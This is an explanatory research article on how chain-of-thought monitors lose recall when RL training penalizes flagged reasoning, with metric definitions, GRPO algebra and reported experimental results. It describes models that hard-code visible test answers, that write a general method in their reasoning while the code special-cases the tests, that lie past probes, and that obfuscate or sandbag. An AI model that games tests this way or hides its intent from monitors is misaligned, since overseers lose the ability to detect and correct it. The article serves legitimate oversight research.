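# How reasoning monitors lose recall when reinforcement learning penalizes the reasoning they flag

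## Reward hacking, reasoning monitors and what recall measures

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use a second language model, called a reasoning monitor, to read that text and flag signs of cheating. OpenAI already runs such monitors on its most advanced models, according to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Developers could also use the flags in training, so that a model loses reward whenever its reasoning looks like cheating. In several experiments since 2025, models trained this way kept cheating but stopped writing about it, and a monitor that had caught most of the cheats came to catch very few. Some reinforcement learning terms and a little arithmetic are needed to measure how much a monitor has lost and to tell whether the model cheats less or only writes about it less.

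### Rewards from unit tests

In reinforcement learning, a coding model typically makes a group of complete attempts, called rollouts, at a programming problem. A computer runs the code from each rollout against unit tests, which call the code with a given input and compare the result with the right answer. It then converts the outcome into a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that rollouts scoring above their group's average become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. The coding experiments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used 16 problems per training step, with 16 rollouts for each problem, and each run lasted 400 steps.

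Unit tests are a large part of why reinforcement learning took hold in programming. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) notes that they give the same result every time and that a computer can run them by the million, but that such rewards are open to hacking unless someone designs them carefully. A test checks a few inputs, while the person who wrote the problem wanted code that works on all of them. A reward hack is an output that exploits this gap to earn the training reward without doing the intended task.

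*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case of reward hacking in a training environment built from a public collection of beginner-level Python problems. Each problem has three tests. The model sees two of them, and the reward depends only on those two. One problem asks for a function that takes a list and a string and joins them into a tuple, Python's name for a fixed sequence of items. A correct solution takes one line of code. A model trained on the test reward instead wrote a function that checks whether the list matches the one in either visible test and, if so, returns that test's expected answer. The function passes both visible tests and earns the full reward, but it returns nothing for any other list, so it fails the third test.

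Models can also hack rewards without this kind of hard-coding. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, the model could redefine the function that was supposed to test its code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes subtler methods available to agents that repair whole software projects, including looking up the fix that a human programmer had already submitted.

### What the monitor reads

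The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer or action. In the tuple example, the model reasoned briefly and openly that it had only two specific cases to deal with, so "we can hardcode the results." The monitor of Anwar and colleagues, a language model of modest size, received the problem and this reasoning but not the code. It was instructed to check the reasoning for three things: a statement that outputs are hard-coded, an admission that the solution fits only the given tests, and an outline of a general solution. The monitor judged that the reasoning showed an intention to hack, a verdict called a flag.

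In that run, the flag only went into a log. Training used the test reward alone, so this was a task-only run, which researchers use as the control. With a monitor penalty, the same flag would also have lowered the rollout's reward.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the founding experiment with such a penalty in March 2025. As Duzan and Stickland summarize it in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), reading the chain of thought caught reward hacks better than watching the model's actions alone, but optimizing against the monitor led to obfuscation. Zhou and Tao describe the same finding in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), writing that the penalty can suppress the visible evidence faster than the behavior. Obfuscation here means reasoning that no longer lets a given monitor detect a hack that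 still happens. It need not be intentional, since a penalty on flagged reasoning favors any change that removes the flag, whether or not the model stops hacking.

Outsiders could not rerun the experiment. Wong and colleagues list its setup as closed source, and *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a workshop abstract about open models, notes that earlier demonstrations existed only on closed internal infrastructure. Without access to the environment, nobody else can recount the hacks with different tests, swap the monitor, or find out whether a weaker penalty would have led to different behavior. This is why there is interest in reproducing the result on models that anyone can download. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to its own models' chains of thought, because monitoring works only while the reasoning stays informative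 and legible.

### Four outcomes and the rates they yield

Set the monitor's verdict against what the output really was, and every rollout lands in one of four cells.

| | Output is a hack | Output is not a hack |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the reasoning | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Monitor does not flag it | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Recall is the share of true hacks that the monitor flags:

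$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Recall is also called the true-positive rate or sensitivity. Duzan and Stickland's "monitor detection rate" is the same fraction applied to a different kind of event. They insert an irrelevant detail into a prompt, keep the cases where it changed the model's answer, and measure how often a monitor finds the detail's influence in the reasoning.

The false-positive rate looks at the right-hand column and gives the share of non-hacks that the monitor flags anyway:

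$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

The true-negative rate, or specificity, is one minus the false-positive rate. Accuracy, which Anwar and colleagues plot over training, is the share of verdicts that are right, $(TP + TN)$ divided by the number of rollouts.

A monitor's recall and false-positive rate tend to rise together. Many monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging an output. Wong and colleagues had a language model grade outputs from 0 to 10 and set the threshold to flag 5% of non-hacks in a validation set. Their trained model wrote no chain of thought, so the judge read the output itself, but the same trade-off applies. A lower threshold would have caught more hacks and flagged more non-hacks. Rewording a monitor's instructions has a similar effect. When Anwar and colleagues dropped their monitor's third question, which treats a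 missing general solution as a sign of hacking, false positives fell somewhat and missed hacks rose correspondingly.

Accuracy has a different weakness, because it depends on how common hacks are. If one rollout in a hundred is a hack, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate and has a recall of zero. Accuracy can also mislead when hacks are very common. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models on deliberately faulty rewards until 87% of their outputs, on average, were hacks. A monitor that flagged every output would be 87% accurate on average.

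For this reason several groups report a score called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of the two rates that matter. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, define it simply as the product

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{recall} \times \text{true-negative rate}$$

A monitor with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.05), or about 0.90. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a monitor that always flags or never flags gets 0, as *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) notes.

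A more elaborate version exists for experiments that deliberately cause the bad behavior and compare it with a control. Some outputs that count as hacks would have occurred without the faulty reward, and missing those should not lower a monitor's score. If the model trained on the faulty reward has hack rate $h_1$ and the control has hack rate $h_0$, the fraction of hacks attributable to the faulty reward is $(h_1 - h_0)/h_1$. Yan and Hewitt divide the monitor's recall by this fraction, cap the result at 1, and multiply it by the geometric mean of the true-negative rates on the two models. For one of their coding models the hack rates were 0.67 and 0.15, so the attributable fraction is 0.52/0.67, or about 0.78, and a monitor that flagged 78% of the hacks would get full credit for recall.

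The correction can run out of real cases. Guan and colleagues describe a large training run in which g-mean² on a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) seemed to drop late in training. This happened because the prompts meant to induce sandbagging had almost stopped having any effect, and the score was counting ordinary wrong answers as sandbagging that the monitor had missed, not because the model had begun to hide something. Under a stricter filter, too few valid cases remained after about step 600 to report a score.

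### Where the ground truth comes from

A monitor's log gives the table's row totals (flagged and unflagged) but not its column totals (hacks and non-hacks). Calculating recall requires the number of all hacks, including those the monitor missed. The false-positive rate requires the number of non-hacks, and accuracy requires both. All three therefore require ground-truth labels, which are verdicts on the outputs that do not depend on the monitor.

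In coding experiments, the label usually comes from hidden tests that do not affect the model's reward. Anwar and colleagues count a rollout as a hack when it passes the two visible tests and fails the hidden third. Zhou and Tao show one test and hold out two. Yan and Hewitt score every output with both the correct reward and the faulty one, and call it a hack when the faulty reward is higher.

These labels don't depend on the monitor, but they can be wrong. A sincere program with a bug can pass two tests and fail the third. That is probably why Yan and Hewitt's control models, which trained on the correct reward, still met the definition of hacking on 11 to 15% of coding problems. The opposite error is also possible. Zhou and Tao point out that a hard-coded program will pass every available test if it covers enough cases. In a human review of 126 exploit rollouts from their run without a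 monitor, 82% were plain hard-coding of the visible test, and the rest are unclassified in the surviving records. Labels can be even less reliable outside programming. Anwar and colleagues had one task that involved translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. They had no easy and reliable way to check whether a translation kept the meaning, so part of their ground truth is another language model's judgment.

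Even with good labels, a recall figure applies only to one monitor reading one model on one set of tasks. Duzan and Stickland tested seven reasoning models without training any of them. When the prompt told a model to act on an irrelevant detail and conceal having done so, the monitor detected 60 to 94% of the changed answers. When the same detail appeared as a casual aside, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four settings. Yan and Hewitt found that their monitor flagged only 18% of hacks on average across three models and three tasks, with no monitor penalty anywhere in training. Low recall at the end of a penalized run is therefore weak evidence about the penalty unless it is compared with the same monitor's recall on a task-only run.

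### A thousand rollouts before and after a penalty

A hypothetical example shows what goes wrong when a developer watches only the number of flags. Suppose the monitor never flags an honest rollout. A model trained on the task reward produces 1,000 rollouts, of which 800 are hacks, and the monitor flags 760 of them, so recall is 95%. The developer then adds a monitor penalty, trains the model further and samples another 1,000 rollouts. This time 600 are hacks and the monitor flags 12 of them, so recall is 2%.

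Flags on the developer's dashboard have fallen by 98%, from 760 to 12, but hacks have fallen by only 25%. Undetected hacks have risen from 40 to 588.

Some of the improvement is real. Had recall stayed at 95%, the monitor would have flagged 570 of the 600 remaining hacks, so the decline in hacking accounts for 190 of the 748 flags that disappeared. The other 558 disappeared because the monitor stopped catching hacks that still happened.

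Now imagine a second developer whose penalty worked. Only 13 of that model's 1,000 rollouts are hacks, and the monitor flags 12 of them.

| | Before the penalty | After, first developer | After, second developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 800 | 600 | 13 |
| Flagged hacks | 760 | 12 | 12 |
| Unflagged hacks | 40 | 588 | 1 |
| Recall | 95% | 2% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 96% | 41% | 99.9% |
| g-mean² | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

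Both developers see the same 12 flags. The reason is plain from the way the count arises:

$$\text{flags} = (\text{hacks} \times \text{recall}) + (\text{non-hacks} \times \text{false-positive rate})$$

When the last term is zero, a count of 12 tells us only the product of the number of hacks and the recall. The same count could come from many hacks with poor recall or a few hacks with good recall, and the log doesn't show which.

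A realistic false positive rate makes the flag counts even more misleading. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of honest rollouts, the rate Wong and colleagues used to set their thresholds. The first developer's model has 400 honest rollouts, which add 20 flags for a total of 32. The second developer's model has 987, which add about 49 for a total of 61. The model with 13 hacks now gets nearly twice as many flags as the model with 600, so a developer who chose the model with fewer flags would choose the one that hacks more.

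Real training runs have produced this kind of ambiguity. Zhou and Tao trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on coding problems with two related monitors in the reward, using three runs for each monitor. The monitors measured how early in its reasoning the model settled on its eventual answer, so they were not strictly reasoning monitors, but they played the same part in training. The median monitor score was zero at the end of all six runs, but 9 to 16% of outputs were hacks in three runs and 88 to 94% were hacks in the other three. Runs with the same monitor differed only in their random seed. Held-out tests clearly separated the two groups. Among outputs that passed the visible test, 70 to 79% also passed the held-out tests in the runs with less hacking, compared with at most 3.4% in the runs with more. Three runs per monitor are too few to estimate how often each result occurs, but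 they show that a median monitor score of zero is compatible with both low and high rates of hacking.

The columns of the table are much harder to fill in outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less monitorable because it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Either better behavior or lower recall could therefore explain the drop in flags. OpenAI has other grounds for calling Astra better aligned, including a separate suite of alignment evaluations, and its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instruct the model to evade. The improvement may well be real, but its size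 can't be determined from the flag count.

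## Why penalizing flagged reasoning can reward concealment

Penalizing flagged reasoning rewards a model for being flagged less often, whether it hacks less or only stops writing about hacking. A short algebraic derivation, made for this reference, shows when each outcome is likely. It simplifies by treating a few rates as fixed for a whole training run, although experiments show that some of them change.

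### What each kind of rollout earns

Let $T$ be the task reward, which is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails. Let $F$ be 1 if the monitor flags the reasoning and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty:

$$R = T - \lambda F$$

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) used a reward of this form in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, with a simple text search as the monitor. They point out that if an undesired behavior earns a high task reward, the model gets the highest total reward by continuing the behavior and hiding the reasoning behind it.

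Suppose that $\lambda$ is 1 and that the monitor flags every hack stated in the reasoning and nothing else.

| Rollout | Task reward | Flag | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hack stated in the reasoning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hack not stated | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A hack that the reasoning doesn't mention receives the same reward as an honest success. Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ doesn't change this, because neither rollout is flagged and so the penalty is zero for both.

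### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Within each group of rollouts on the same prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the rollout's advantage, and its sign determines whether the rollout becomes more or less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends only on how the rollout compares with the others in its group.

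In a group of four with one rollout of each kind, the honest success and the unstated hack each get a reward of 1, while the honest failure and the stated hack each get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the first two and −1 for the other two. Training therefore reinforces the unstated hack as much as the honest success, and discourages the stated hack as much as the honest failure.

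When GRPO scores only finished rollouts, it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The −1 for the rollout that admits the hack therefore applies to both the admission and the hard-coded program, while the +1 for the rollout that doesn't admit it applies to both the hard-coded program and the reasoning that leaves it out. The two effects on hard-coding cancel, leaving pressure against admitting it.

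*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) generalizes this calculation using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. An update changes the frequency of any output trait by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each rollout's probability. If that factor rises in proportion to the advantage, the sign of the covariance between trait and advantage gives the direction of change. The calculation for the group of four follows.

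| Trait | No penalty | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks, stated or not | +0.29 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Hacks and states it | +0.14 | −0.25 | −0.38 |
| Hacks without stating it | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.23 |

The penalty helps here, removing the pressure toward hacking at $\lambda = 1$ and reversing it at $\lambda = 2$, but only because there is a stated hack to punish. If a second unstated hack replaces the stated one, the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 1 for any $\lambda$, and the covariance for hacking returns to +0.29, its value without the penalty. If all four rollouts are unstated hacks, their rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the group doesn't push the model to stop hacking.

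A trait can become very common this way even if it isn't part of the reward criteria. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in the prompt, and rewarded only correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation.

### When honest attempts earn more

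A model can't choose to succeed honestly, only to make an honest attempt that may fail. Let $p$ be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, $r$ the monitor's recall on unstated hacks, and $f$ its false-positive rate. Assume that a hack always passes the visible tests. An honest attempt then earns $p - \lambda f$ on average, and an unstated hack earns $1 - \lambda r$. Honesty pays only if

$$p - \lambda f > 1 - \lambda r, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \lambda (r - f) > 1 - p$$

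The right-hand side is what a hack gains in task reward over an honest attempt, and the left-hand side is what it loses in extra penalties. With $p = 0.5$, $f = 0.03$ and $\lambda = 1$, recall on unstated hacks must exceed 53%. Doubling $\lambda$ lowers the requirement to 28%. The requirement stays above $f$ however large $\lambda$ is, so no penalty weight helps if the monitor flags unstated hacks no more often than honest work.

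The recall in this condition is for hacks that the model doesn't describe, which the monitor has to detect from indirect signs such as a missing general solution. A developer would normally have only the recall for all hacks in a task-only run, which may be 95% because the model describes nearly all of them openly.

The required gap also varies widely with difficulty. Anwar and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, when it could reason first, solved 69% of the beginner-level Python problems at the first attempt but only 7% of a sample of hard mathematics problems. At $\lambda = 1$, recall would have to exceed the false-positive rate by 31 percentage points on the Python problems and by 93 points on the mathematics problems. Their actual coding reward added 1 for unflagged reasoning and subtracted 1 for flagged reasoning. Because GRPO removes any constant that all rollouts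 share, this is equivalent to $\lambda = 2$, which reduces the required gap on the Python problems to about 15 points.

False positives can make the condition impossible to meet. When Anwar and colleagues gave a Llama model the monitoring instructions they had written for a Qwen monitor, the Llama model flagged 53.1% of non-hacks in a mathematics sample. Even perfect recall would have left a gap of only 46.9 points, which is too small at $p = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$. After they rewrote the instructions, the false-positive rate fell to 13.4%, so a recall of about 64% would have been enough.

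Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived a condition of the same form in *Rate or Fate?*, a fuller analysis of unreliable rewards. They modeled GRPO as natural selection among kinds of rollout, with tests that sometimes accept bad programs and reject good ones. In their model, good programs take over if the tests accept them more often than bad ones, and die out if the tests accept them less often. The size of the difference affects only the speed. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial errors in the reward, accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicted. Evidence from real test suites is more mixed. As the theory predicts, wrong programs that passed weak tests did not spread in any of three sets of runs in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), but in two sets they didn't die out either.

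### Why a single recall figure is too optimistic

GRPO compares rollouts only within a prompt, so the condition applies to each problem separately. If a monitor catches every unstated hack on half the problems and none on the other half, its average recall is 50%, but hacking on the second half increases expected reward at any penalty weight. Similarly, an average $p$ of 0.5 may combine problems the model always solves with problems it never solves, and the incentive to hack is concentrated in the latter. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports similar unevenness, with undeserved rewards for real bugs clustered on certain tasks in runs whose averages looked harmless. Errors may also cluster within a group, since its rollouts all answer the same prompt. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that several mathematical treatments of faulty rewards assume errors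 do not cluster this way.

A bigger problem is that training changes $r$. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, ran an experiment similar enough to test the arithmetic. They trained Llama models on questions where an undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. To detect lies, they used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. With recall $r$, a lie earns $2(1 - r) - r = 2 - 3r$ on average, so truthful answers should earn more than lies once recall exceeds one third.

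With GRPO, keeping the model honest took a probe recall much higher than a third. Over 85% of answers were deceptive when recall was below roughly 70 to 75%. One probe had a recall of 57%, but the model trained against it lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all of its answers scored below the detection threshold. That recall was measured on lies in the original dataset. During training, the model produced lies that the probe missed, and GRPO reinforced them.

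The relevant value of $r$ is therefore the monitor's recall on the least detectable hacks the model can find, which nobody knows before training. Cundy and Gleave did get honest models from the same procedure when recall was high enough. At around 70% recall, they could also reduce lying toward zero with a stronger KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model drifts from its starting point. They trained the model on a second model's predictions of the reward, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to a monitor that reads reasoning directly.

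### How hacking can fall and then return

A model with three kinds of rollout (stated hacks, unstated hacks and honest attempts) is enough to produce an early improvement that later reverses. Suppose 70% of rollouts are hacks at the start, but only 0.1% of rollouts are unstated hacks. The monitor flags 95% of stated hacks, 5% of unstated hacks and 3% of honest attempts. Half of honest attempts succeed, and $\lambda$ is 1. The average reward is then 0.05 for a stated hack, 0.47 for an honest attempt and 0.95 for an unstated hack.

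We now assume that each kind of rollout grows exponentially at a rate equal to its average reward, and we rescale the shares so they always add up to 100%. Rad and colleagues derive a growth rule of this form for a version of GRPO with a KL penalty. The time units are arbitrary.

| Training time | Hacks | Recall on all hacks | Flags per 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 95% | 673 |
| 5 | 24% | 85% | 229 |
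| 10 | 31% | 12% | 58 |
| 15 | 82% | 5% | 47 |

Hacking falls at first because nearly all hacks are stated, and stated hacks earn less reward than honest attempts. Unstated hacks grow fastest from the start, but at first they are too rare to affect the total. By time 10 they outnumber stated hacks by more than ten to one, and the hack rate is climbing again. The flag count falls throughout. A developer who stopped at time 5 would see a real reduction in hacking and a monitor that still seemed to work. In the coding runs of Anwar and colleagues, hacking also fell for about 400 steps under a monitor penalty before it returned.

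The return depends on the model already producing some unstated hacks. If their initial share is zero, it stays zero, since GRPO can only reweight what the model already samples. But one in a thousand is enough, since a run like Wong and colleagues', with 256 rollouts per step for 400 steps, would contain about 100 such rollouts even if training never made them more common. Experimenters also often encourage hacks. Anwar and colleagues first fine-tuned their coding models on hard-coded programs with no reasoning attached to make sure that hacks would occur, which may also have made unstated hacks easier to find. Chance matters too, since only one of three runs learned to evade the Llama monitor with its rewritten instructions when Anwar and colleagues trained on the mathematics problems.

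The assumption that an unstated hack always passes is reasonable for hard-coding two visible tests, where the model only has to copy the expected answers from the prompt. Other hacks may take some working out. If an unstated hack succeeds with probability $q$, the condition becomes

$$\lambda (r - f) > q - p$$

and when $q$ is below $p$, honesty pays even if the monitor flags both kinds of rollout equally often. Leaving out reasoning can be costly. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving equations while its monitor predicted that it would fail. The model learned to skip steps in its chain of thought, which fooled the monitor, but its accuracy dropped from almost 100% to about 60%. Skaf and colleagues call reasoning load-bearing when the model uses its specific words to solve the task. A model under pressure may reword load-bearing reasoning rather than drop it,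 in which case $q$ can stay high.

The success rate of honest attempts, $p$, also tends to rise during training as long as those attempts remain common, because GRPO reinforces honest successes over honest failures. In the earlier example with $f = 0.03$ and $\lambda = 1$, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the required recall from 53% to 23%. The rise in $p$ makes hacking fall further early in training and can delay its return. It prevents that return only if the monitor can still catch some unstated hacks or the model becomes very good at the task. With the rates used in the last table, honest attempts would have to succeed more than 98% of the time to earn more than unstated hacks.

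## Programming, mathematics and formalization tasks with a monitor in the reward

Anwar and colleagues added a monitor's verdict to the reward on three tasks and compared the results with runs rewarded only for the task. Their study, first published in February 2026 and revised that October, is the most detailed so far on models that anyone can download. It covers more than 240 training runs at an estimated $100 each, so a university group could afford to repeat the main comparisons. With the monitor in the reward, hacks were common at the end of training on all three tasks, and the monitor missed most of them. But on two of the tasks it also missed most hacks in the task-only runs, so it is harder to tell how many of the misses the penalty caused.

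### Three rewards with known loopholes

The first task uses MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a collection of 974 problems and the source of the tuple example. Each problem has two visible tests and one hidden test.

The second task, BigMath, consists of almost 62,000 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved in fewer than a tenth of its 64 attempts. The answer checker is deliberately faulty and accepts any negative number as well as the right answer, so a model can earn the full reward on a problem whose answer is 1 by submitting −2.

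The third task uses Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The model must translate a statement from ordinary mathematical English into Lean, leaving a placeholder for the proof. The roughly one thousand statements are at the level of school olympiads or undergraduate courses. The model earns the reward if its translation compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it as well formed, even if it doesn't match the original statement. For example, a theorem that asserts only "True" compiles.

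| | MBPP | BigMath | Lean 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at the start of training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
| What earns the reward | Passing two visible tests | A correct or negative answer | A statement that compiles |
| What counts as a hack | Passing those tests but failing the third | A negative answer that is wrong | A statement that compiles but that a judge model finds unfaithful |
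| How hacks were seeded | Fine-tuning on hacks | Hints in the prompt | No seeding described |
| Training steps | 1,500 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Anwar and colleagues repeated each setting with three random seeds, though their final figures for Lean average only two seeds. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the monitor on every task. Training on MBPP and BigMath also started from that model, so the monitor there was no more capable than the model it monitored.

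On MBPP, the monitor reward was +1 for unflagged reasoning, −1 for flagged reasoning and 0.5 for a rollout with no reasoning. Omitting the reasoning therefore earned more than having it flagged, but less than writing reasoning that the monitor accepted.

Researchers seed hacks because small models can be slow to find them. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes an attempt to avoid seeding, using about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for hacks.

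For MBPP, Anwar and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for eight programs on each of 150 problems, telling it to pass only the visible tests. They kept the programs that passed those tests and failed the third test, then briefly fine-tuned the model on them. For BigMath, the system prompt included an instruction to maximize reward and several hints that negative answers earn more. The Lean prompt contained no such hint, so the model seems to have found the Lean loophole through reinforcement learning alone.

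### Hacking and accuracy at the end of training

The figures below are averages over the last 100 training steps. "Correct reward" refers to runs without the loophole, where the model had to pass all three tests on programming tasks, give the right answer on mathematics tasks, and, on formalization tasks, write a faithful statement that compiled.

| Task | Reward | Hacks | Correct outputs | Monitor accuracy | Possible recall |
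|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task only | 95.7% | 3.3% | 92.5% | 92–97% |
| MBPP | Task and monitor | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% | 1–40% |
| MBPP | Correct reward | 7.0% | 78.3% | 92.1% | 0–100% |
| BigMath | Task only | 99.1% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 31–32% |
| BigMath | Task and monitor | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 3–7% |
| BigMath | Correct reward | 2.6% | 23.6% | 90.2% | 0–100% |
| Lean 4 | Task only | 85.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% | 1–19% |
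| Lean 4 | Task and monitor | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0–0.8% |
| Lean 4 | Correct reward | 7.2% | 34.1% | 78.7% | 0–100% |

On MBPP, with the monitor in the reward, hacking fell for about the first 400 steps, then rose again as the monitor stopped catching it. The model with three kinds of rollout predicts this pattern. One problem from such a run asked for a function that removes any nested tuple from a longer tuple. The reasoning described a correct general method: going through the items one by one and skipping those that are themselves tuples. The code instead compared the input with the two visible test cases and returned the expected answer for whichever one matched. The monitor found no intention to hack because it read only the reasoning, not the code.

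The penalty still had some lasting benefit on MBPP. After 1,500 steps, about a quarter of the programs passed all three tests, compared with 3% in the task-only runs and 78% with the correct reward. The hack rate varied across runs, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

On BigMath, the penalty slowed the rise in hacking but made almost no difference to its final level. On Lean, the penalty increased the final share of outputs that were hacks from 85% to 98% and reduced the share that were faithful translations that compiled from 14% to less than 1%.

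The monitor also flagged honest work, which makes the Lean result less surprising. In the runs with the correct reward, its accuracy and the hack rate imply that it flagged between 15% and 23% of non-hacks. Honest statements also often failed to compile, and even in those runs only about 43% of outputs compiled. If the monitor flagged honest attempts more often than hacks with innocent-looking reasoning, the penalty would have increased the advantage of hacking.

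### Converting accuracy to recall

Anwar and colleagues report the monitor's accuracy rather than its recall, but accuracy still puts limits on recall. With a hack rate $h$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

$$\text{accuracy} = h\,r + (1-h)(1-f)$$

The false-positive rate $f$ is unknown but lies between 0 and 1, so $f = 0$ gives the lowest recall consistent with the reported accuracy and $f = 1$ gives the highest. In the task-only runs on MBPP, for example, only 4.3% of outputs were non-hacks. Even if the monitor judged all of those correctly, the other 88 percentage points of its accuracy had to come from flagged hacks. Hacks made up 95.7% of outputs, so recall was at least 92%.

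With the correct reward, the same calculation allows any recall from 0 to 100%, because hacks were so rare in those runs that the monitor could have missed every one and still scored around 90%.

On every task, the monitor's range of recall in runs with the monitor reward lies entirely below its range in task-only runs. The drop is largest on MBPP, where task-only recall was highest. The monitor missed 32 to 75 hacks per 1,000 rollouts in the task-only runs and 435 to 715 in the penalized runs. Undetected hacks became at least five times as common, even though hacking overall fell by a quarter.

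In the task-only runs, flagging every output would have given 95.7% accuracy, slightly more than the monitor achieved, so high recall alone doesn't show that the monitor could tell hacks from honest programs. Better evidence comes from the runs with the correct reward, where the same monitor flagged at most 8.5% of the honest model's non-hacks.

### One checkpoint with every case counted

The range of 1% to 40% for recall is wide, but Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, published full counts for a model trained in the same way. They trained three Qwen models on 782 MBPP problems with the task and monitor rewards, then chose the one that hacked most in its final training rollouts. They wanted a badly obfuscated model on which to test a method of restoring recall. Before applying that method, they sampled four outputs on each of 192 problems that the model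 had not seen in training.

| | Hack | Not a hack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 654 | 102 | 756 |
| Total | 663 | 105 | 768 |

Hacks made up 663 of the 768 outputs (86.3%). The monitor caught 9 of them, a recall of 1.4%, and wrongly flagged 3 of the 105 non-hacks, a false-positive rate of 2.9%. Its accuracy was about 14.5%, and 102 of its 111 correct classifications were non-hacks it did not flag. A monitor that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of 13.7%.

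Recall is lower than the false-positive rate, so a flagged output was slightly less likely to be a hack than an unflagged one. The gap is weak evidence, since a monitor that flagged 12 of these outputs at random would flag three or more non-hacks about one time in five. But the counts do rule out the possibility that the monitor catches a substantial share of this model's hacks.

The follow-up picked the model that hacked most often out of three, so its hack rate isn't typical. The average hack rate in the original MBPP runs was 72%. Very low recall probably is typical, though. If the monitor's false-positive rate in the original penalized runs was also 2.9%, its average accuracy of 28.5% in those runs implies a recall of about 2%. Even a false-positive rate of 20% would imply a recall of only about 8%.

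### Low accuracy without a penalty

On BigMath and Lean, monitor accuracy fell sharply in the task-only runs, where the monitor had no influence on training. Anwar and colleagues take this as evidence that obfuscation can arise without any pressure on the reasoning. This affects how to interpret the rest of the evidence, because a loss that also occurs without the penalty can't be attributed to it.

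However, a monitor that rarely flags anything loses accuracy simply because hacks become more common, even if the reasoning reveals as much as before.

A repeat of the Lean experiment with Google's Gemma-4-12B-IT shows how large this effect can be. In the task-only runs, hacks rose from 5.6% to 83.2% of outputs and monitor accuracy fell from 73.5% to 17.1%. A monitor with a constant recall of 5% and a constant false-positive rate of 22% would have fallen from 73.9% to 17.2% accuracy, almost exactly as observed. These rates are hypothetical, and others would fit too, but they show that accuracy could have fallen this much without any change in the reasoning. The monitor may have been poor at detecting hacks from the start.

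With the penalty, Gemma's hack rate reached 97.6% and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. At the same constant rates, accuracy would have been 6.8%, so the change in the mix of outputs doesn't explain Gemma's whole decline.

In Lean, any statement that compiles but is unfaithful is labeled a hack, even if it leaves out a condition by mistake, but the monitor is instructed not to flag honest mistakes. Some of the hacks counted as missed early in training, before empty statements became dominant, may therefore have been ordinary mistranslations.

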